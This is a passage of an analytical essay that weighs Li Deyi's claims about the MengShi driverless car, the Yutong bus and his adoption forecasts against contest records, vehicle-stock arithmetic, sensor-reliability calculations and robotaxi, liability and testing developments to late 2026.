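The 2012 car and the MengShi of the 2018 paper are probably not the same vehicle, or at least not in the same state. According to Wang, the 2012 car had three computers, while the later MengShi has one. Li and Gao's software platform was Visual Studio 2013, a programming tool that Microsoft released nearly a year after the run. Either the engineers rebuilt the car or they used its name for a series of cars. The Kurzweil Library's description of the 2012 car as a third-generation prototype supports the second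 explanation.

Li and Gao also write that the 2012 car used the driving brain framework, but neither Wang nor the report on eChinacities mentions a driving brain. Li was using the term by 2015, in his essay on brain cognition, and he and Zheng wrote that year that they were still designing a circuit board for it. It looks as though Li's group applied the name to the 2012 car later. The car's software may already have kept its decisions separate from raw sensor data, but the news reports don't give enough detail to tell. The run is therefore only weak evidence for the driving brain, though it is good evidence that the team could build a driverless car.

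Li's part in the run is also less clear than the later papers suggest. Li and Gao say that he led MengShi's development. Wang says Xu was in charge, and China Daily (2014) calls Xu the leader of a research team at a university that had worked on self-driving since 2004. The eChinacities report describes Li as an academician at the test site who explained the technology's possible uses. Perhaps Xu ran the university's team and Li the wider collaboration.

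### The Future Challenge

According to Li and Gao, MengShi came second in the Future Challenge in 2011 and 2013 and won it in 2012, 2014 and 2015. China Daily confirms the wins in 2012 and 2014, and press releases from the lidar maker, Velodyne (2013) and Velodyne (2015), confirm the second place in 2013 and the win in 2015.

These were small contests. Eleven vehicles took part in 2013, on a 23 km course where they had to recognise traffic lights, find a way round roadworks and make a U-turn. The 2015 contest had 20 teams and a 13 km course with urban, off-road and highway sections, though teams could skip the off-road part. Judges scored the vehicles on safety, smartness, smoothness and speed. Overtaking was added only in 2015, three years after the run to Tianjin.

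Velodyne's 2015 release also complicates Li's pride in his simple sensors. According to the release, the winning university used the 64-line lidar as its "core sensing technology", as did the other cars in the top five. Velodyne was advertising, but rival teams could easily have spotted a false claim about the sensor on the winner's roof. Li's boast was about 2012 and may well be true of that year. But by the time he made it, in December 2016, his partners had won the country's main contest with the lidar he was glad to have done without. Li and Gao credit the contest wins to MengShi in a paper that lists no Velodyne lidar among MengShi's sensors.

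A contest win also cannot show how much the driving brain contributed. The top five in 2015 shared a main sensor, so that sensor does not explain why one of them won. Better decision software might, but so might better tuning, better cameras or luck. *Task specific performance evaluation of UGVs* (2014) comes closer to a useful breakdown. It rates five vehicles from the 2012 contest on perception, driving on marked roads, driving in unmarked areas and replanning a route, but these are still ratings of whole vehicles. The scoring methods were also still being developed in 2012 and 2015. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) write in *China's 12-Year Quest of Autonomous Vehicular Intelligence* that the organisers developed them gradually between 2009 and 2020.

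The contest has since grown to 76 teams. Xi'an Jiaotong University, where Zheng Nanning's group built its learned alternative to the usual chain of modules, won the real-traffic event in 2024 for the fifth time in a row, according to the university's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins fifth consecutive championship* (2024). The trophy was for the whole car, so it is no better evidence for Zheng's learned design than a trophy was for Li's driving brain.

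### The Yutong bus

At the test site in 2012, Li said that the researchers were working on traffic lights and crossroads, which a motorway does not have. On 29 August 2015, a Yutong bus passed 26 sets of traffic lights on the road from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. Yutong (2015) reported that the bus covered the 32.6 km in busy traffic without human assistance, changing lanes, overtaking and reaching 68 km/h. Zhang and colleagues add that a third party checked the run. The route was harder than the motorway in some ways, but 26 lights is a small sample, since software that misread one light in a hundred would still get all 26 right about three times in four.

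Li and Gao count the bus as a driving brain vehicle, and a 10.5-metre hybrid bus differs greatly from a sport utility vehicle. If their design works as they say, the decision software should have moved from one to the other with little or no change. Yutong started its driverless research in 2012, according to Xinhua's *Trial operation of driverless bus successful in China* (2015), so the bus took about three years. Much of that time may have gone into steering, brakes and sensors, which any design would have needed. Li and Gao do not report how much of the decision software the engineers had to rewrite.

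The sensors varied as much as the vehicles:

| Vehicle | Lidar | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| MengShi in Li and Gao's paper | Two single-line, one four-line, one eight-line | 3 |
| MengShi in the 2017 speed-control paper | One 32-line, one four-line, one from the maker SICK | 7 |
| Future Challenge winner, 2015 (Velodyne) | 64-line as the main sensor | Not given |
| Yutong bus (Xinhua) | Four, types not given | 2 |

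Li's group could therefore have properly tested its main claim by keeping the decision software fixed, changing the sensors or the vehicle, and recording the hours of reprogramming and the number of interventions before and after. Repeating the test with a conventional design would have shown how much work the fixed data format saved. Li and Gao write that they verified the platform with various sensors, but their results section contains only the contest placings and the runs to Tianjin and Kaifeng.

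Yutong's deputy chief engineer, Tang Wang, told Xinhua that the bus needed better technology and legal support before it could enter service. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving vehicles, called the run a significant accomplishment but noted that Yutong had given no timetable. In December 2016, Yutong gave China's transport minister a ride at 40 km/h around a 2.02 km test track in Beijing. This was a less demanding demonstration than the run to Kaifeng, which took place in open traffic.

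In his interview with Zhejiang Online that same month, Li treated the staff shuttle at Yutong's plant as proof that driverless vehicles had arrived. Driving a set route on a factory site is much easier than driving on a public road, as Li partly acknowledged when he compared it to ports and airport shuttles. Still, running a bus every working day will reveal faults that don't appear on a single trip, and engineers could have learned more about reliability from a log of the shuttle's trips and breakdowns than from the drive to Kaifeng.

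## When Li said driverless cars would arrive and what they would need

Li's 2016 claim that driverless vehicles had already arrived was the safest of his predictions. In 2015, Li and Zheng had predicted that over 80% of the vehicles on the road would drive themselves by about 2025, and that people would drive only occasionally, for pleasure. They also expected professional drivers to gradually disappear and private car ownership to decline. They named no country or level of automation, but cars that people drive only for pleasure would have to be able to drive without a human.

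In 2016 Li used a much wider definition of intelligent driving. Besides the Yutong shuttle and similar vehicles in ports and airports, his examples included underground and high-speed trains and cars that park themselves. He mentioned that Beijing's automated trains still carry a driver for emergencies. All of these existed, so he was right, but they have little bearing on when a car will be able to drive itself on a city street.

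Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *自动驾驶量产的难点分析及展望* ("Difficulty analysis and prospect of autonomous vehicle mass production"), wrote that mass production "is coming" but gave no date. They advised starting with specific settings and named three technical difficulties: energy, driving cognition and drive-by-wire (steering and braking by electrical signal). Including drive-by-wire was a change of mind for Li, who in 2015 had thought the car itself was more or less finished. *Research on Development Strategy of Unmanned Driving Technology* (2018), which cites the paper, recommends research in the same three fields.

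In November 2020 Li gave a new date, predicting that 70% of all vehicles in use in China, old ones included, would be self-driving by 2033. Ding and Yang (2020) reported this for Xinhua in *自动驾驶加速推进仍面临三大追问* ("Three questions still face automated driving"). The forecast again did not specify a level of automation. It seems to be his latest dated forecast, though he may have revised it since.

Optimism was common at the time. West (2016), in the Brookings Institution report *向前行驶* ("Moving forward"), expected driverless cars to reach the market by 2021, a much smaller change than their making up four-fifths of the traffic. The engineering association IEEE had forecast a 75% share for driverless cars by 2040.

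### Whether the numbers could have worked

China replaces its vehicles too slowly for the 2015 forecast to come true. Zhao, Cui and Liu (2026), in a Chinese blue book on the large-scale use of automated driving, put retail sales of new-energy cars in 2025 at 12.809 million, or 54.0% of the passenger car market, which implies total sales of about 23.7 million cars. Assuming another three million lorries and buses a year, ten years of sales at that rate come to 267 million vehicles. The Ministry of Public Security counted about 353 million registered cars, lorries and buses at the end of 2024. If every vehicle sold from January 2016 had been driverless, and none had been scrapped, driverless vehicles would still have made up only about 76% of that total.

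Li and Zheng wrote of vehicles "on the road", so their forecast can be read more charitably as counting only vehicles being driven at a given time. A shared car spends far more of the day on the road than a private one. If each of those 353 million vehicles now runs for an hour a day and a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) runs for twelve, then 23.5 million robotaxis, about one year's car sales, could do 80% of the driving. On this reading, the forecast was possible in theory. It also fits their belief that private ownership would decline, whereas the forecast is otherwise hard to reconcile with their doubts about private cars.

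The 2033 forecast was possible when Li made it, but it no longer is if "self-driving" means driverless. To reach 70% of today's stock by then, every new vehicle would have had to be driverless from about the autumn of 2024. Starting in January 2027 would give 53%. If cars that only assist a human driver also count, the share in 2033 would be a little over 60%, close to Li's figure, assuming that four in ten cars sold from 2020 to 2026 have such systems and nearly all cars sold afterwards do.

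### What was on the road in late 2026

Level 2 assistance, which the driver has to supervise, has spread fast. Zhao and colleagues cite ministry figures for 2026 showing it in 70.5% of new passenger cars. About 34.2% of new cars also have navigation assistance, which can follow a route, changing lanes and taking exits. The driver remains fully responsible in law. Many owners hardly use these functions, partly because they find them awkward or don't trust them.

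Level 3 driving has barely begun in China, which conditionally approved its first two models, Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, in December 2025. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that one suits motorways and the other congested city traffic, and that both are confined to designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing. The industry ministry was still working on a second batch in October, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). In December, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that BYD had also obtained a permit. The Volkswagen and BYD permits allow testing but not the sale of level 3 cars to the public.

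Driverless taxis operate commercially, but on a small scale. Zhao and colleagues list over 1,000 vehicles for Baidu, over 1,700 for Pony.ai (in May 2026) and about 1,300 for WeRide (in April), which gives the three main Chinese operators roughly 4,000 worldwide. Pony.ai expected to pass 3,000 by the end of the year, according to Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026). Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026) reported that the company began pilot service there on 16 November with a mass-produced model developed with Toyota. Even 10,000 robotaxis would be about 0.003% of China's vehicles. The 2015 forecast, on its more lenient reading, required 23.5 million vehicles, so it was too high by a factor of several thousand.

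Li and Zheng wrote that driver assistance was only one step from automated driving, that automated driving was one step from full autonomy, and that the industry would take both steps sooner than people expected. This is probably where the forecast went wrong. An assistance system can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because a person can catch them. When nobody is watching, the same mistakes cause crashes, and the manufacturer has to show in advance that they will be rare. Driver assistance has gone from a novelty to standard equipment, but this has not brought cars that drive unsupervised much closer to private buyers.

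Later forecasts mostly predict a slower arrival. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s and projects a more gradual path. Chen Bing (2025), in *无人驾驶,我们准备好了吗?* ("Driverless cars: are we ready?"), reported an industry view that level 3 would be common by 2030, level 4 would arrive between 2040 and 2050, and cars able to drive themselves everywhere might come later. Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94% by 2035* (2025) forecasts that level 3 and above will reach 24% penetration worldwide by 2035. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) is more hopeful. It expects driverless cars to be mainstream by 2030, which it defines as 10% of new cars being capable of level 4.

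### The one-in-a-million argument

Li and Zheng were also confident because they calculated that satellite, camera and radar navigation would all fail together only one time in a million. They put the figure for an experienced driver at one in a thousand, and concluded that the machine was 100 to 1,000 times more reliable and that its spread was unstoppable.

Shared causes of failure change the result a great deal. Suppose that a share *β* of each method's failures strikes all three at once. With *p* for the failure rate of each method, the chance of losing all three is roughly

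$$P = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^3$$

If *p* is 0.01, as Li and Zheng assumed, and a tenth of failures are shared, the chance that all three methods fail together is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand, which makes the machine no better than the driver. For the machine to be even 100 times better, fewer than one failure in a thousand could be shared, which is hard to achieve with equipment in the same car. If MengShi's single computer had crashed, for example, all three methods would have failed at once.

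If the car needs two of the three methods to drive, rather than any one, the failure rate rises to about one in 3,400. If it needs all three, the rate is one in 34, about thirty times that of Li and Zheng's human driver. The right figure depends on the situation. A car on an empty motorway might manage for a while with one method, but at a junction it needs a camera to see the traffic lights and something that can detect a lorry crossing its path.

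A sensor that fails silently is even worse, because the software keeps relying on its data. Ding and Yang describe research at the University of California, Irvine, which found that false satellite signals could mislead a system combining several sensors and make the car lose control. Some of the devices for sending such signals cost little more than $200. Such an attack uses one bad input to make the combined system fail, which the extra sensors are meant to prevent.

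Li and Zheng describe the figure for human drivers as one penalty in 1,000 drives, or one accident in 1,000 hours of driving, and treat these as the same. They give no unit for the navigation failure rate of one in a million. If that were the chance of failure at each sensor reading, and the car took ten readings a second, its navigation would fail about once every 28 hours.

Li's largest omission is decision-making. A car that knows exactly where it is can still pull out in front of a lorry, so perfect navigation can't bring the accident rate below the rate of dangerous errors in its decision software. The omission is odd because Li's theory puts remembering and deciding at the centre of driving.

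Actual results are good, though much more modest than the calculation. Zhao and colleagues quote an official of Beijing's demonstration zone, who said the leading companies' level 4 cars had one at-fault accident per 300,000 to 400,000 km. At an average of 30 km/h (my assumption), that is one per 10,000 to 13,000 hours. This rate is around ten times better than that of Li and Zheng's driver, but 75 to 100 times worse than one per million hours. Zhao and colleagues also cite research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over more than seven million miles, a six- to sevenfold improvement.

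Nearly a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis also stopped at the same time in Wuhan because of a system fault. A machine's faults can be copied to other machines as easily as its skills, and a reliability figure for a single car doesn't include the risk of many cars failing at once.

### The ten points of 2015

Li and Zheng set out ten points on which they thought the field was converging:

1. Reliability will keep improving, but no car will ever be free of accidents, even at one failure in ten billion.
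2. Better-equipped roads will help, but research should concentrate on the car.
3. Cars will need several kinds of sensor, and there is more than one good way to combine them.
4. Assistance, automated driving and full autonomy are each one step apart.
5. The car's mechanics are mature, and human and machine must both be able to drive (dual control).
6. Changes to ethics and traffic law will hardly affect liability, which will still fall on the manufacturer or the person responsible for the vehicle.
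7. Commercial vehicles will come into service before people buy intelligent cars privately.
8. Countries are building test sites and working towards standard tests.
9. Data from cars can improve traffic management and the response to accidents.
10. The car will follow the phone as the next great connected device, the industry will boom, and there will be no ceiling on prices.

#### Shared vehicles and cost

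Li and his colleagues' best prediction was the order in which different kinds of driverless vehicles would arrive. They estimated that the hardware for one vehicle would cost about 1 million yuan, which made them pessimistic about private cars. The cost per hour of use supports their view. Over five years, 1 million yuan of equipment costs about 550 yuan per hour in a car that runs one hour a day, and about 46 yuan per hour in one that runs twelve.

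Driverless vehicles did come first to fleets. Zhao and colleagues rate ports and mines as the most commercially mature setting, and describe an open-cast mine in Inner Mongolia where six people remotely monitor 100 driverless trucks. Li and Zheng had also singled out "road trains" for freight, and two companies now run convoys in which driverless lorries follow a lead vehicle. One of them, Pony.ai, plans to deploy 500 to 1,000 driverless lorries within two or three years, with hardware about 70% cheaper than in its previous generation (Ma, 2026, *Pony.ai's autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization*).

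But cost was only part of the obstacle. Pony.ai's complete 2027 robotaxi costs less than 230,000 yuan, under a quarter of what Li and Zheng allowed for the equipment alone, yet people still can't buy a driverless car for private use. Cheap hardware went into assistance systems instead. These now appear in cars costing less than 100,000 yuan, although Li and Zheng had expected prices without a ceiling. Zhao and colleagues report that Pony.ai's robotaxis earn a monthly profit per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but they doubt that the model will work in smaller cities with fewer passengers.

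#### The car or the road

China has since put much effort into the option Li ranked second. Its vehicle-road-cloud programme places cameras, radar and radio units along the road, sends their data to passing cars, and uses cloud computing to coordinate traffic. Twenty pilot cities have installed more than 60,000 devices.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue for the programme because a car on its own has to choose the best action from the partial information its sensors provide. A roadside camera can detect a child hidden from the car by a parked van. They consider the programme essential for advanced automation, but concede that it is expensive, that its coverage is patchy, and that a car relying on it is vulnerable when the connection drops.

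Zhao and colleagues report 23% lower collision risk per 10,000 km in the Beijing zone, and 30% shorter delays and queues. The zone's operating centre helped produce their blue book, so these figures come from an interested party. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that cities have overbuilt without a business model, that carmakers and city platforms use incompatible data formats, and that the benefits reach only a few demonstration roads.

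So far this favours Li and Zheng. A car that needs roadside equipment can drive only where somebody has installed and maintained it, while a car that can drive without the equipment can still use it where it exists. Tsinghua AIR also puts the car's own intelligence first and treats road and cloud as a safety margin. Managing traffic with data from cars, as Li and Zheng hoped to do, is a better reason for the programme than driverless cars are.

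#### Sensors

The leading robotaxi operators agree with them on sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and the main Chinese operators also combine several types. The important exception is Tesla, which relies on cameras alone. Zhao and colleagues count about 59 Tesla robotaxis in Texas in June 2026, most with a safety monitor, against more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles. The evidence for driverless service at scale therefore comes almost entirely from cars with mixed sensors, though this doesn't prove that cameras alone can't be enough.

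#### Dual control and liability

Private cars have kept dual control, but robotaxis increasingly run with nobody in the driver's seat. In August 2025 the American road safety agency announced exemptions for robotaxis built without some manual controls. Robotaxis now rely on remote support and on their own ability to stop safely, rather than on Li's rule that a human must always be able to step in.

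The rule also matters most, and is hardest to apply, at level 3, where a person who has legitimately stopped watching must take over when the car signals. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can refocus, understand the danger and steer out of it in a second or two, and that takeover clauses may let manufacturers shift their own risk onto customers. Li and Zheng's comparison with a rider and a horse doesn't address this problem, because a rider doesn't stop paying attention for long periods and then suddenly have to take control at speed.

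This is why Li and Zheng's view of liability was too relaxed. The manufacturer and the person responsible for the vehicle are still the main candidates, but it is hard to decide which of them should pay when the car was driving and the human reacted late. Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent about how far China has settled this. In one chapter they write that revised liability and insurance rules have resolved the central dispute, and in another that the traffic law still assumes a human driver and gives no clear basis for assigning blame when the system is active. Germany's 2021 law added a third party, a technical supervisor who oversees the driverless car remotely, whom Li and Zheng's division of liability does not obviously cover.

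#### Testing

Standard tests have taken longer than the 2015 list implied. China published its first mandatory safety standard for levels 3 and 4 in July 2026, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the release of the final text in September. The standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. That is a more sensible target than one in a million, but someone still has to measure it. Zhao and colleagues find almost no agreed standards for judging performance on open roads.

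More than 1,500 vehicles have driven over 70 million km in the Beijing zone, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026), so there is plenty of driving to assess. But companies keep changing the software through wireless updates, and an update can fix one fault while causing another. A car that receives new driving software every few weeks would have to repeat Li's ladder of tests each time, unless its makers could show which steps they can safely skip.
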